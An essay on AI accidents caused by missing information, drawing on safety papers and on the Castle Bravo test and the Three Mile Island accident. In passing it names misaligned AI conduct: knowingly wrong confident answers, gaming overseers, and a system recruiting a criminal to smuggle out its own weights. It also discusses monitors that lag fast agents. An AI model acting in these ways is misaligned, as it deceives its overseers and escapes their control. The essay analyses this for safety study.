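# Accident risk from capable but incompletely informed AI systems

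## What counts as an AI mistake, and how it differs from misuse and misalignment

An AI system can do serious damage that nobody wants, even while pursuing the goal its makers gave it, because it lacks a fact. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, gives the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid. (An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running commands or using websites, rather than only answering questions.) The agent doesn't know that one transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line, burns it out and causes a power cut.

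The agent in this story need not be stupid or hostile. It may run grids better than any human dispatcher. At a real utility, somebody would probably have known about the line, perhaps the inspector or whoever wrote the work order, and the trouble would be that this knowledge didn't reach the agent. Shah and colleagues name this problem but focus on hostile users and hostile AI systems, which they judge more likely to do great harm.

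### The four risk areas

They sort the dangers of AI by who, if anyone, means harm, because the answer decides which countermeasures can work. Their concern is severe harm, meaning harm large enough to damage humanity significantly, though the sorting applies to smaller harms as well. It has four parts:

- Misuse: a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. A hacker gets its help in attacking critical infrastructure.
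- Misalignment: an AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. It gives confident answers that survive human scrutiny, for example, and knows that they are wrong.
- Mistakes: an AI system's actions cause harm that the system did not know they would cause. The power grid belongs here.
- Structural risks: harm comes from the interaction of many people, organisations or systems, and no single one of them could have prevented it by changing its own conduct.

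Shah and colleagues distinguish mistakes from structural risks by timescale, since nobody intends the harm in either case. A mistake happens over a short run of outputs, during which the surroundings stay roughly the same. Structural harm builds up slowly enough that, in principle, people have plenty of time to counteract it.

The four areas overlap, and Shah and colleagues do not claim that they cover everything. A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it smuggle out its own weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), which would be both misalignment and misuse. The grid case would be both a mistake and misuse if a saboteur had deleted the maintenance record to make the agent overload the line.

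### What it means for a system to know

All of this depends on the word "knowingly", which is hard to apply to a neural network. Shah and colleagues instead ask what caused the harm. They call an AI system's behaviour misaligned if its outputs cause harm for intrinsic reasons that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present somewhere in the system or in the process that trained it. The system does not have to be able to state the factor. If researchers could train a probe (a small program that reads a model's internal activity) to detect it, the factor counts as something the system knew.

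Extrinsic reasons lie in surroundings that the system was never told about. Their example is a joke about death that would normally be funny, told to a user who is at a funeral. The joke is a mistake because the harm depends on the funeral, which the system has no way of knowing about.

This test is most useful for deciding where to look for a problem. In principle, an investigator can find misalignment by examining the model alone, because an overseer who could read everything the system knew would catch a plan whose side effects it was hiding. The same overseer would find nothing wrong inside the grid agent, because the agent doesn't have the fact about the line. To find a mistake before it happens, somebody has to compare the information the system has with the place where it will work.

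A drawback of the test is that some honest errors count as misalignment. Shah and colleagues imagine a stock-trading system whose training rewards it for making money and penalises it when it gets caught trading on inside information. Such training may select for a system that "honestly believes" its trades are legitimate. They still count this as misalignment because the false belief comes from the training.

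The paper's present-day example of a mistake fits the category less well. An AI system failed to recognise a sarcastic text and passed on, as serious advice, its suggestion to add glue so that cheese sticks to pizza. The system had the text, and a better reader would have seen the joke. The failure could still count as a mistake if nothing inside the system registered the sarcasm, so that no probe could have found it. But then it is unclear why the training that left the system so poor at recognising sarcasm is not itself an intrinsic reason. The classification seems unclear in cases like this, where a lack of skill is hard to separate from a lack of information.

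### Skill, information and the right goal

It helps to distinguish skill from information, and both from goals. The pizza system lacked skill, while the funeral joke came from missing information. A system that games its overseers has the wrong goal, and may have plenty of skill and information.

Medicine offers a clearer example of missing information than the pizza case. Shah and colleagues point out that clinicians often pass on important facts by word of mouth, so an AI system that reads only the digital records can make a poor decision even if it is as good at diagnosis as any of the clinicians. Teaching it more medicine would not help. Information can also be lost within an AI system. When a system splits a large task into nested smaller ones, the part working on a sub-problem may lack the aims and constraints that shaped the whole, and the part that assembles the results may lack information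 about how unreliable some of them are. Shah and colleagues compare this with the Challenger space shuttle disaster, where upper management did not take low-level concerns seriously enough.

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) calls an AI system aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. An aligned system can still make mistakes. For example, an assistant might buy apples because it thinks its operator likes them, when the operator prefers oranges. An aligned system can also misunderstand an instruction, fail to recognise a bad side effect because it does not know enough about the world, or build an unaligned AI system while trying to build an aligned one. In Christiano's account, more knowledge would make the system a better assistant but would not make it more aligned. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI risk,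 Christiano used the more exact name "intent alignment".

Christiano draws the line between mistakes and misalignment slightly differently from Shah and colleagues at DeepMind. He allows an aligned system to make moral errors as well as factual ones, so a trading system that believed its owner wanted insider trading could be aligned but badly wrong. Shah and colleagues would call it misaligned. The disagreement matters for beliefs a system acquires in training, but not for facts that never reached it. Under both accounts, the grid agent is well-meaning but mistaken.

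Telling whether an AI system had a bad goal or lacked a fact is harder than the definitions suggest. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a policy brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes two fictional blackouts involving the same electric utility. In the first, an engineer accidentally puts simulated data showing a huge oversupply of energy into a public feed that the utility's software reads. The software shuts down several large plants, causing a regional blackout. A year later, the utility is using a new version that discards obviously bad data. When a heat wave sends prices soaring, the software earns large profits by rapidly ramping its plants up and down. It does not account for wear on the equipment, and dozens of turbines eventually fail, causing another blackout.

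Arnold and Toner classify the earlier blackout as a robustness failure, because the system received abnormal input, and the later one as a specification failure, because the system pursued a goal subtly different from what its owners intended. But broken turbines earn nothing, so a system with the same profit goal and a decent model of wear would have run them less hard. The later blackout, during the heat wave, may therefore have resulted as much from a lack of knowledge as from a bad goal. Customers could not have told the difference, and the engineers might have argued about it for months.

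*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses "accident" for any "unintended and harmful behavior" that results from poor design, a definition meant to include badly specified goals. In its running example, a cleaning robot causes an accident if it knocks over a vase because its designers rewarded it only for moving a box, or if it switches off its own vision so that it finds no messes. Much of this would now be called misalignment, which adds to the confusion over the word "accident". The paper treats separately the case of a system that has the correct objective but goes wrong because its beliefs are poor, such as a robot that learned its methods in an office and applies them on a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

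The broad 2016 wording still appears among the definitions of AI safety collected in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses the term "accident" more narrowly. It separates accidents from misuse and misalignment, and lists accidents among the things that make every other risk worse. In what follows, an accident is harm that no person or AI system intended, whether or not any AI was involved. A mistake is an accident in which an AI system causes harm without knowing that its actions would do so. If a system knowingly harms people while pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, the harm is not an accident in this sense, even if it surprises the developer.

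### When it pays to check

An agent that lacks a fact can often look for it or ask. Christiano thought an aligned system should decide whether to ask by weighing how important the decision is, how confident it is in its current guess and how annoying the question would be. These three factors can be combined in a one-line calculation.

Suppose a hidden fault is present with probability p. Acting on it costs L. Checking first costs c, which may be money, delay or the patience of the person who has to answer. Assume for the moment that a check always finds the fault and that finding it averts the loss. An agent that acts without checking then loses p times L on average, and an agent that checks pays c. Checking pays when

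p × L > c

Take p = 0.01, L = 1,000 and c = 5. The expected loss is 10, twice the price of a check, so the agent should look. Over a thousand such decisions it would spend 5,000 on checks and avoid about ten failures that together cost 10,000. Two other agents face the same line with the same true odds:

| Agent | Probability it uses | Loss it counts | Expected loss as it sees it | Does it check at a cost of 5? |
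|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed and aligned | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 | Yes |
| Misinformed | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 | No |
| Misaligned | 0.01 | 100 | 1 | No |

The misinformed agent cares about the whole loss but thinks the fault is ten times rarer than it is. The misaligned agent knows the true odds but cares about only a tenth of the loss. Both calculate an expected loss of 1, so neither checks for the fault, and an investigator with only the log of their actions could not tell which of them burned out the line. Raising the stakes would not distinguish them either. The rule depends only on the product of the probability and the loss as each agent counts them, so if the misaligned agent always counts a tenth of the loss, both agents start checking when the true loss passes 5,000.

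New information distinguishes the two agents. Given the inspection records, the misinformed agent arrives at 10 and checks. The misaligned agent doesn't change its behavior, because it already had the right probability. A probe of the kind Shah and colleagues have in mind would, in principle, find the true probability only in the misaligned agent. Their test also depends on where a false estimate came from. If the agent uses 0.001 because nobody connected it to the maintenance log, the reason is extrinsic and the result is a mistake. If it uses 0.001 because training penalized it every time it paused to ask, the reason comes from the training process, and they would presumably call the same act misalignment.

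An error much smaller than a factor of ten can also lead the agent to skip the check. With these figures the break-even probability is 0.005, so any estimate below half the true value is enough. Real checks also miss faults. A check that finds the fault only half the time saves 5 on average and costs 5, so there is no reason to run it. An agent that consults an out-of-date maintenance database learns nothing from the check.

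### What capability changes

Capability matters here mainly because it can raise L, the loss when an action goes wrong. Amodei and colleagues observed in 2016 that a system which only makes recommendations has limited potential for harm, while one that controls an industrial process directly can do harm that people cannot necessarily correct. A more capable agent can take more kinds of action, and people who have seen it do well tend to let it. Suppose the utility gives the agent a whole region because it ran one district so well, and L rises from 1,000 to 100,000. The agent still lacks the inspector's report, so it is as likely to be wrong as before, but the average loss from an unchecked action rises from 10 to 1,000.

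Higher stakes make an agent more careful only if it has considered the fault but underestimated its probability. By the rule, the misinformed agent, which puts p at 0.001, now expects a loss of 100 and checks. If the possibility has not occurred to the agent at all, its p is in effect zero, so its expected loss stays at zero however large L is, and it does not check. Higher stakes also don't help when the agent does not know how large the loss would be.

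More capable systems should make fewer mistakes, and Shah and colleagues consider better capabilities a major part of the remedy. A more capable agent might infer from odd readings that a line is failing, or judge better when to interrupt someone with a question. But greater capability makes up for missing information only if the agent can see some trace of it.

Wide use also raises the loss because copies of one model may well share the same blind spots, while those of human dispatchers differ somewhat from person to person. Arnold and Toner give the example of a fleet of self-driving cars that all run the same image recognition algorithm, so one flaw could make any of them crash.

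### From a mistake to loss of control

Loss of control is worse than a burnt-out line, which can be repaired. It means that people can no longer halt, correct or reverse what a system does in time to prevent serious harm. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition for AI agents working inside the companies that build them.

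Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared existing definitions of loss of control. They found that several, including the International AI Safety Report's, require that no clear path back to control remain, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily require this. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, use a broader definition. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and hold that people can lose it without any AI system gaining it, through systems far below superintelligence. The definition used here depends on whether serious harm occurs before anyone can stop it, so a blackout that engineers repair within a week can still count.

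Chin and colleagues also describe control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, which helps locate where a mistake enters. Sensing fails when information arrives distorted, too coarse or too late, and this is where the grid agent fails. Whether its operators then lose control depends on their own loop, in which they have to notice the overload, decide what to do and do it. A single mistake leads to loss of control when the agent already has permissions broad enough to cause serious harm, and when that harm is complete, or has spread too far to reverse, before the operators have finished responding.

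In Arnold and Toner's story of the simulated data, somebody corrects the bad feed within a few seconds, but the software has already triggered the shutdown of several plants. Even an off switch within reach might not have helped. Carlucci and colleagues make the same point about real safeguards, which can be valid and still come too late. Using public material on how AI developers monitor their own agents, they question whether monitoring with a 30-minute lag can keep up with the agents' speed. An agent that issues one command a second would issue 1,800 in that time.

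Stix and colleagues argue that once a system has enough access and permissions to cause a catastrophe, a "pure malfunction" could set one off without any misalignment. Their example is a rare string of characters that made early GPT language models explain an unrelated word. The grid agent does not malfunction in that sense, since it does what its makers built it to do with the facts it has, but the argument also applies to it.

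They then conclude that people should assume loss of control will eventually follow, because nobody can rule out every malfunction over a system's whole working life. This is harder to accept. Some malfunction is close to certain over a long life, but one that is also large, fast and hard to undo is much rarer, and they expressly give no estimate of how likely it is. Their argument is still cause for concern, because solving alignment would not rule out loss of control through a malfunction.

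Their practical advice does not depend on that further step. They recommend giving an AI system only the permissions its task requires, which caps L in the calculation even if nobody knows p. On the grid, the agent could shift load freely within set limits but would have to ask a person before exceeding them, and that person may have read the inspection report.

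## Castle Bravo: a weapon test that ran at two and a half times its predicted yield

Somebody at a real utility would probably know about the faulty power line, but in other accidents nobody has the missing fact because nobody has measured it. The American physicists who designed Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954, lacked such a measurement. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, they expected the bomb to release about 6 megatons (the energy of six million tons of TNT), but it released 15.

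### The lithium that was supposed to do nothing

A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy by fusing deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Tritium is scarce and decays, so it helps if the bomb can make its own as it explodes. Bravo's fuel was lithium deuteride, a solid compound of lithium and deuterium. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives the lithium as 40 percent lithium-6. The rest was the slightly heavier isotope lithium-7. Three reactions matter:

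- lithium-6 + neutron → tritium + helium
- tritium + deuterium → helium + fast neutron
- lithium-7 + fast neutron → tritium + helium + slower neutron

The designers counted on a cycle that starts with lithium-6. A neutron turns lithium-6 into tritium, which then fuses with deuterium, releasing energy and another neutron. They assumed lithium-7 would contribute nothing. The philosopher Toby Ord notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) that they had even removed much of the lithium-7 from the fuel before the test.

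But the neutrons from fusion were fast enough to break lithium-7 apart, which made more tritium and left a neutron free to strike more lithium. The National Interest's *America's Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon Almost Killed The People Who Helped Build It* calls this a "tritium bonus". The extra tritium fueled more fusion, which produced more fast neutrons. Lithium-7 contributed more energy than lithium-6, and it later became the main ingredient of American hydrogen bombs.

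The yield may have surprised the designers less than the usual story suggests. The Nuclear Weapon Archive puts the highest yield they thought possible at 8 megatons. But Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, a history based on the testers' own records, cite a radio message sent eleven days before the test in which the designers gave an upper limit of about 15 megatons, "which is not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations". William Ogle, who led the scientific group, had already set the distances for aircraft using an even higher limit of his own. That may have saved lives, because a generous limit could protect the crews even if no one knew what might push the yield that high.

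### Why fallout reached inhabited islands

Rongelap, an inhabited atoll, lies about 110 miles from the test site. According to the National Security Archive (2024), the fallout there looked like snow, and children played with it while others kept working outdoors. Kunkle and Ristvet give an estimated external dose of 130 roentgens for people on Rongelap Island, about 33 times the limit that the military task force set for its own personnel. Many developed skin burns and some lost hair. The islanders could not go home until 1957. Ash also fell on the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, a Japanese fishing boat about 85 miles east of the explosion. All 23 fishermen fell ill, and one later died.

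Kunkle and Ristvet argue that fallout would have reached the atolls even at the expected yield, because the forecasters had the wrong picture of the cloud. The forecasters treated the source of dangerous fallout as a column 15 miles wide that stopped at the base of the stratosphere, about 60,000 feet up. They expected debris above that height to stay aloft or, falling at their standard rate of 5,000 feet an hour, to take at least 12 hours to land. By then it would have spread out and lost much of its radioactivity.

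Ivy Mike, a hydrogen bomb test in 1952, had seemed to support this, since searchers could account for only about 5 percent of its debris. But the top of Bravo's cloud spread to about 100 miles wide, and coarse grains of coral fell from it quickly. The first grains reached the northern islands of Rongelap Atoll within five hours.

The forecasters had added safety margins, but these could not make up for leaving most of the cloud out of the forecast. They counted 12 hours of fallout instead of 6, included particles down to 70 micrometres instead of 100, and widened the danger sector by 15 degrees on each side instead of 10.

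Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, publicly blamed a shift in the wind, but the task force's commanders found that the forecast for the important upper winds was only about 10 degrees off, which was within normal error. Critics at a 1994 congressional hearing charged that the winds at 20,000 feet were already blowing toward Rongelap before the test. If the commanders knowingly accepted the harm, it would be harder to call the exposure an accident. Kunkle and Ristvet reply that debris in those winds would have drifted at most 20 miles east before sinking into the trade winds, which would have carried it back.

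Their account fits the photographs of the cloud, although one of them worked at Los Alamos, which designed the bomb, and the other at a Defense Department agency. It is harder to say how much the extra yield added to the fallout. Union, a 7-megaton test later that spring, gave Rongelap a dose of only 3.4 roentgens, compared with the 180 that someone who stayed there throughout would have received from Bravo. But Union exploded on a barge in deep water, so its cloud held less coral.

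The task force patrolled the official exclusion zone mainly to stop other countries from learning the yields, and the zone's boundary did not indicate where fallout might land. The *Lucky Dragon* was about 25 miles outside the zone. The task force also searched a separate sector downwind for ships that fallout might reach, but its radar aircraft did not detect the boat.

In July 1953, Harold Plank, who had watched Ivy Mike from an aircraft, reported possible fallout from the top of its cloud. His report gave reason to doubt the picture of the cloud, but the task force treated it as an academic question. The task force had evacuated the nearest inhabited atoll before Mike, but planners tried to avoid evacuations for the 1954 tests because they had a smaller budget and Mike had appeared clean.

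Sampling seawater after Mike might have changed their minds by finding some of the missing debris. Scientists first mapped fallout this way after Bravo, when they arranged at short notice to sample seawater across a large area following a later test, Yankee.

### Two days before the evacuation

Even after the explosion, a faster evacuation would have reduced the radiation dose. About eight hours after the detonation, an automatic radiation monitor on Rongerik, the next atoll, went off its scale. The weather crew there had no training in reading it. The officers on the command ship thought an off-scale reading could also mean that the instrument was broken.

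A survey aircraft then reported no contamination at a time when it should have been near Rongerik. It had changed its route and never gone there, which the officers did not know because they worked out its position from the time elapsed on its planned route. That evening they asked for two more surveys, but both messages sat in the ship's radio room for about 12 hours. A destroyer began evacuating Rongelap Island at sunrise on 3 March, two days after the test.

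The islanders had felt the blast and guessed that the powder was fallout. Although nobody had given them instructions, Jabwe, the island's health practitioner, closed the wells and cisterns and told people not to drink the water.

### A calculation that was right

In 1942, Edward Teller, a physicist in the weapons programme that later built Bravo, worried that an atomic bomb might make the nitrogen in the air fuse, in a reaction that would spread around the world. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, the physicist Hans Bethe found unjustified assumptions in Teller's figures. Further calculations before the first bomb test in 1945 also suggested that the air would not ignite. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a 1946 report, LA-602, which remained classified until 1973.

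The report, now public through Los Alamos National Laboratory, compares two rates. Fusing nitrogen nuclei would add energy to the hot air. Meanwhile, electrons would radiate energy away, and because air is so transparent, most of that energy would escape. The fire can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss, so the physicists calculated a safety factor:

safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy gain

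If this stays above 1 at every temperature, the reaction dies out.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the physicists assumed the most dangerous case wherever they were unsure. They gave the nuclei a cross-section (the effective size of the target a nucleus presents) of 2 barns, which assumes that every direct hit causes a reaction. Measurements with neutrons and alpha particles striking nitrogen had found peaks of only about an eighth of a barn.

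Even so, the safety factor stayed above 1, falling to about 1.6 at its lowest, according to the abstract quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*. A value that low would require heating a large volume of air to around 100 billion degrees, far beyond what the bombs then under consideration could do. In a fireball that large, radiation would also take extra energy from the electrons as it escaped.

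The physicists still called further work highly desirable because of the "absence of satisfactory experimental foundations". Teller later recalled in a Web of Stories interview that, after the war, researchers studied the question further through measurements at Oak Ridge and calculations by the physicist Lowell Wood.

Ord uses Bravo to question how much confidence the ignition calculation deserved. By 1954 the Los Alamos scientists knew more about fusion, and they had spent much longer on Bravo's yield, yet they got it badly wrong. Ord argues that when the world is at stake, the chance of a major error should be below 1 percent, and the earlier scientists could not show that it was. Secrecy had prevented outside review, and they had reasons to want the bomb to go ahead. Ord suggests they could have appointed a "red team" to argue against proceeding and another group to analyse the problem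 independently.

Bravo is a fair warning about confidence, but its yield forecast and LA-602 treat missing reactions differently. A yield forecast adds up the reactions on a list, so it counts a missing reaction as zero. LA-602 sets an upper limit on how fast nitrogen can react, which covers any nitrogen reaction the physicists overlooked. Bravo's designers would have forecast far more than 6 megatons if they had made a similar worst-case assumption, that every fast neutron striking lithium-7 made tritium. The LA-602 physicists also considered oxygen, hydrogen from steam over the oceans, and the products of the first reactions. They could still have been wrong about something else, such as how energy escapes.

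### An error within a model and a fact missing from it

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) distinguishes three ways a scientific argument can fail. First, the calculation may contain a mistake, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. Second, the model may leave out something the science of the day could have described, as happened with Bravo. Third, the underlying theory may be inadequate. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it from within.

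A simplified formula shows why more calculation would not have rescued the Bravo forecast:

yield = energy from lithium-6 + energy from lithium-7

The designers set the lithium-7 term to zero. If better work had changed the lithium-6 term by 10 percent either way, the forecast would have been between 5.4 and 6.6 megatons, still far below the actual 15. A faster computer would have made the wrong answer more precise, and a second team using the same list of reactions would have confirmed it.

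Bombarding lithium-7 with neutrons as fast as those from fusion and counting the tritium would have exposed the problem. But people who think lithium-7 is inert have little reason to do this, just as an agent does not check for a fault it has not considered.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg show how much such omissions matter when the forecast risk is tiny. Let X be a catastrophe and A the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

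P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report's argument, if sound, implies a one in a billion risk of catastrophe. Suppose also that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that the risk of catastrophe is one in a thousand if it is. The total risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. A second argument reduces this risk only if it does not share the flaw. So a separate team of the kind Ord proposes would have helped with Bravo only if it had made its own list of reactions or asked what lithium-7 might do.

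### How far the comparison with AI goes

Bravo's designers were experts and did not want to contaminate an atoll. Task force policy was to fire only if the populated islands would be safe. But the designers left a reaction out of their yield prediction, and a highly skilled AI system with a sound goal could make the same kind of mistake, including when it designs new technology.

The comparison is weaker for precautions. Everyone at Bikini knew that the device was dangerous. The task force had chosen a remote site, waited for suitable winds and kept its aircraft well back. Fallout still reached the people of Rongelap, but some of these precautions worked even though nobody had foreseen what lithium-7 would do. An AI agent running what looks like a routine command may have no such warning, and so no reason to take precautions.

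The missing facts also differ in whether they change over time. Lithium-7 behaves the same way every time, so one good experiment would have been enough for every later bomb. An agent that runs a power grid has to keep checking its lines, because a line that is sound in March can be failing in June.

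## Three Mile Island: operators who acted on a false picture of the reactor

The operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania did not know that a valve was open and leaking. This was a simpler fact than the one Bravo's designers lacked, which nobody had measured. Engineers elsewhere had already described how such a leak could mislead control-room staff, and the operators could have stopped it at any time by closing a second valve. By the time they did, two hours and 22 minutes later, the top of the reactor's core was out of the water.

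### How a rising gauge hid an emptying reactor

The reactor heated water under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. This water ran through steam generators, where it boiled a separate supply of water to drive the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, which held water with a cushion of steam above it, regulated the pressure. If the pressure rose too far, a relief valve at the top of the tank let some steam out.

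According to *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, the report of the official inquiry by the President's Commission, the accident began 36 seconds after 4:00 a.m. on 28 March 1979, when the pumps feeding the steam generators stopped. Water had probably leaked into a set of air-controlled valves, a fault that had occurred at least twice before. Pressure in the reactor rose and the relief valve opened. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, the reactor shut down as control rods dropped into the core and ended the fission. But radioactive material in the fuel still gave off about 6 percent as much heat as fission had, and the core would overheat unless water carried that heat away.

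Thirteen seconds into the accident, the pressure had fallen far enough that the relief valve should have closed, but the valve stuck open. A light on the control panel showed that the power that opened the valve had gone off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut. The sociologist Charles Perrow writes in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) that the plant had added this light after an earlier failure of the same valve. The light was a cheap fix that showed the command sent to the valve, not the valve's position.

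No gauge measured the water over the core. The reactor vessel was always full in normal operation, so a gauge had seemed unnecessary, according to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator. The operators relied instead on the water level in the pressurizer. They assumed that if that tank had plenty of water, the reactor below it did too.

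A leak at the top of the pressurizer made its water level a misleading measure of how much water was in the reactor. As the pressure fell, water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam pushed the remaining water up into the pressurizer, so the level gauge rose while the reactor was losing water.

Two minutes into the accident, two emergency pumps started automatically and began injecting about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators saw the water level climbing and feared that the system would "go solid", meaning that water would fill it completely and leave no steam cushion. That would make the pressure hard to control and might damage the plant. Their training had taught them to avoid it. About two and a half minutes after the pumps started, operator Edward Frederick shut one down and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. About a minute later, steam bubbles began to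 form in the reactor and the water level rose again, so the operators drained more water.

### Two hours of plausible explanations

Once the operators believed the valve was shut, they could explain most of what followed. The drain pipe below the valve was hot, and their emergency procedures treated 200°F as a sign that the valve was open. But a valve had been leaking slightly for weeks, so the pipe always ran hot, and some leftover heat was normal after the valve had opened. The shift supervisor remembered readings of around 230°F. The recorded temperature reached 285°F, which would have been harder to dismiss.

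At 4:11 an alarm signalled water at the bottom of the containment building, the sealed structure around the reactor. Frederick learned that the water in the sump was more than six feet deep. He didn't know where it had come from and, in case it was radioactive, recommended turning off the pumps that were moving it to another building. This was a sensible precaution, but the water was also evidence of the leak.

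Shortly after 5:00, the four pumps that circulated water through the core began to shake because they were pumping steam as well as water. The operators feared that the shaking would wreck the pumps or the pipes, so they followed their training and turned off two pumps at 5:14 and the other two 27 minutes later. This ended the forced flow of water through the core.

More than 100 alarms sounded within minutes of the first failure. Craig Faust, the other control room operator, later said he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away because it gave him no useful information. Eight minutes in, Faust found that two valves were blocking the emergency water supply to the steam generators. A maintenance tag had covered one of the warning lights. The blockage did not significantly affect the outcome, but it distracted the crew while they were trying to understand the main problem.

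The operators closed the backup valve at 6:22, but the inquiry could not establish why. On a conference call shortly after 6:00, a representative of Babcock & Wilcox, the company that supplied the reactor, had asked whether the valve was shut. Frederick testified once that a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested closing it, and another time that the crew could think of nothing else to try. Perrow credits someone who had just arrived. That seems plausible, since a person who had not spent two hours explaining the readings would find it easier to doubt the crew's account of them.

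Even then, the operators waited almost another hour before restoring full emergency injection, and they kept it on for only 18 minutes. By 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the 12-foot core was out of the water. Parts of the core reached an estimated 3,500 to 4,000°F.

Rempe, Farmer and colleagues (2012) report that at least 45 percent of the core melted and that nearly 19 tonnes of it moved to the bottom of the vessel. The public did not learn until 1985 that any uranium fuel had melted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *70% of TMI Core Melted in Accident, Scientist Estimates*. Earlier studies had indicated that only metal parts had melted.

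Very little radiation escaped. The NRC estimates that the two million people nearby received about 1 millirem each on average, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. The operators lost control of the core for several hours, but the containment building worked whether or not they understood what was happening.

### Whether the operators should have known

The President's Commission held that falling pressure and a steady temperature "should have clearly alerted" the operators to a leak, and that the accident would have been a minor inconvenience if they had left the emergency pumps on. But it also blamed their training for helping to turn a small event into a dangerous one. Consultants from the Essex Corporation, whom Perrow quotes, traced the human errors to equipment design, the presentation of information and emergency procedures, as well as training.

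Cutting the injection was reasonable given the gauge and the operators' training. Perrow adds that a member of the inquiry and a Babcock & Wilcox engineer agreed that operators had to make this decision before they could know it was wrong. Ignoring the hot drain pipe is harder to excuse, because the procedures covered it and the operators had two hours to reconsider. Still, the pipe was the best evidence they had, and they had learned to ignore it because a valve had been leaking and nobody had repaired it.

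Other people knew more about this danger than the operators at Three Mile Island did. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut the emergency injection. Their reactor was running at only about 9 percent of capacity, and they found the leak before it damaged the core. Babcock & Wilcox sent an engineer named Kelley to investigate, and Kelley wrote a memo urging the company to warn every plant with similar equipment. Separately, Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, described how a rising pressurizer level could lead operators to leave the core with too little water. His report reached the NRC in November 1977 and Babcock & Wilcox the following April.

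Neither warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island. Kelley's memo went to the customer service division, where a manager, Karrasch, did not answer it for months. When a colleague asked Karrasch about it at the water cooler, Karrasch said something like "it's okay, no problem". The colleague wondered whether he meant that going solid was no problem or that uncovering the core wasn't. Babcock & Wilcox sent out the warning soon after the accident.

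Experts at Babcock & Wilcox disagreed about the right advice. Some shared the operators' fear of going solid, which was one reason the memo stalled. The instructions issued after the accident told operators to keep injecting water, but following them proved dangerous at another plant a few months later, and the industry moved back towards the old advice.

### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

Perrow thought that better training or better memos could not have removed the danger. He set out a general theory in the book *Normal Accidents* (1984) and summarised it around 2001 in an encyclopedia entry, Perrow's *Accidents, Normal*. It depends on two properties of a system:

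- Interactive complexity: parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. A chemical plant that reuses waste heat from one process in another is complex in this sense.
- Tight coupling: a failure passes from part to part faster than people can step in, because the process allows no delay, little slack and only one way of doing things.

The steam generators at Three Mile Island, designed by Babcock & Wilcox, were tightly coupled to the reactor. They could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 minutes in other designs Perrow mentions. The design had a commercial advantage because the reactor could keep running when the turbine stopped.

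Either property can occur without the other:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams | Nuclear plants, chemical plants |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines | Universities |

Perrow argued that in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, small failures will sooner or later combine in a way that nobody expected and that spreads before anyone understands it. He called such an accident "normal" because it comes from the design of the system, even if it is rare. A dam is tightly coupled but not complex, so people can understand what is happening when it fails, though it may be impossible to stop. A university is complex, but it is coupled loosely enough to find a substitute for an absent teacher or delay a bad decision.

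By his count, four failures combined at Three Mile Island, and operators could have handled any of them alone. Designers cannot test for every such combination. Operators testified that the plant had one or two thousand valves, and a thousand valves form 499,500 pairs and about 41 billion groups of four. Most of those groups are harmless because the valves do not affect each other, and a linear design keeps them separate. In a complex design, more of the groups matter, and the designers do not know which ones.

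Perrow did not think that sharing every warning with everyone would solve the problem of lost warnings. American utilities sent the NRC about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and the agency had no reasonable system for analysing them. If every plant received every warning, operators would have to remember thousands of them and recognise the right one within minutes. He concluded that society should redesign, scale back or abandon systems whose accidents could kill hundreds of people at once.

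### The case against inevitability

High-reliability researchers, including Karlene Roberts and Todd La Porte, have more faith in organisations and hold that training, learning from experience and a commitment to safety at every level can keep dangerous systems safe. Civil aviation gives their view some support, since even Perrow accepts that its accident rate has fallen. The reforms after Three Mile Island also give it some support. The NRC lists better instruments, new operator training, resident inspectors at each plant and an industry body for safety. It still ranks the 1979 accident as the most serious at an American commercial plant.

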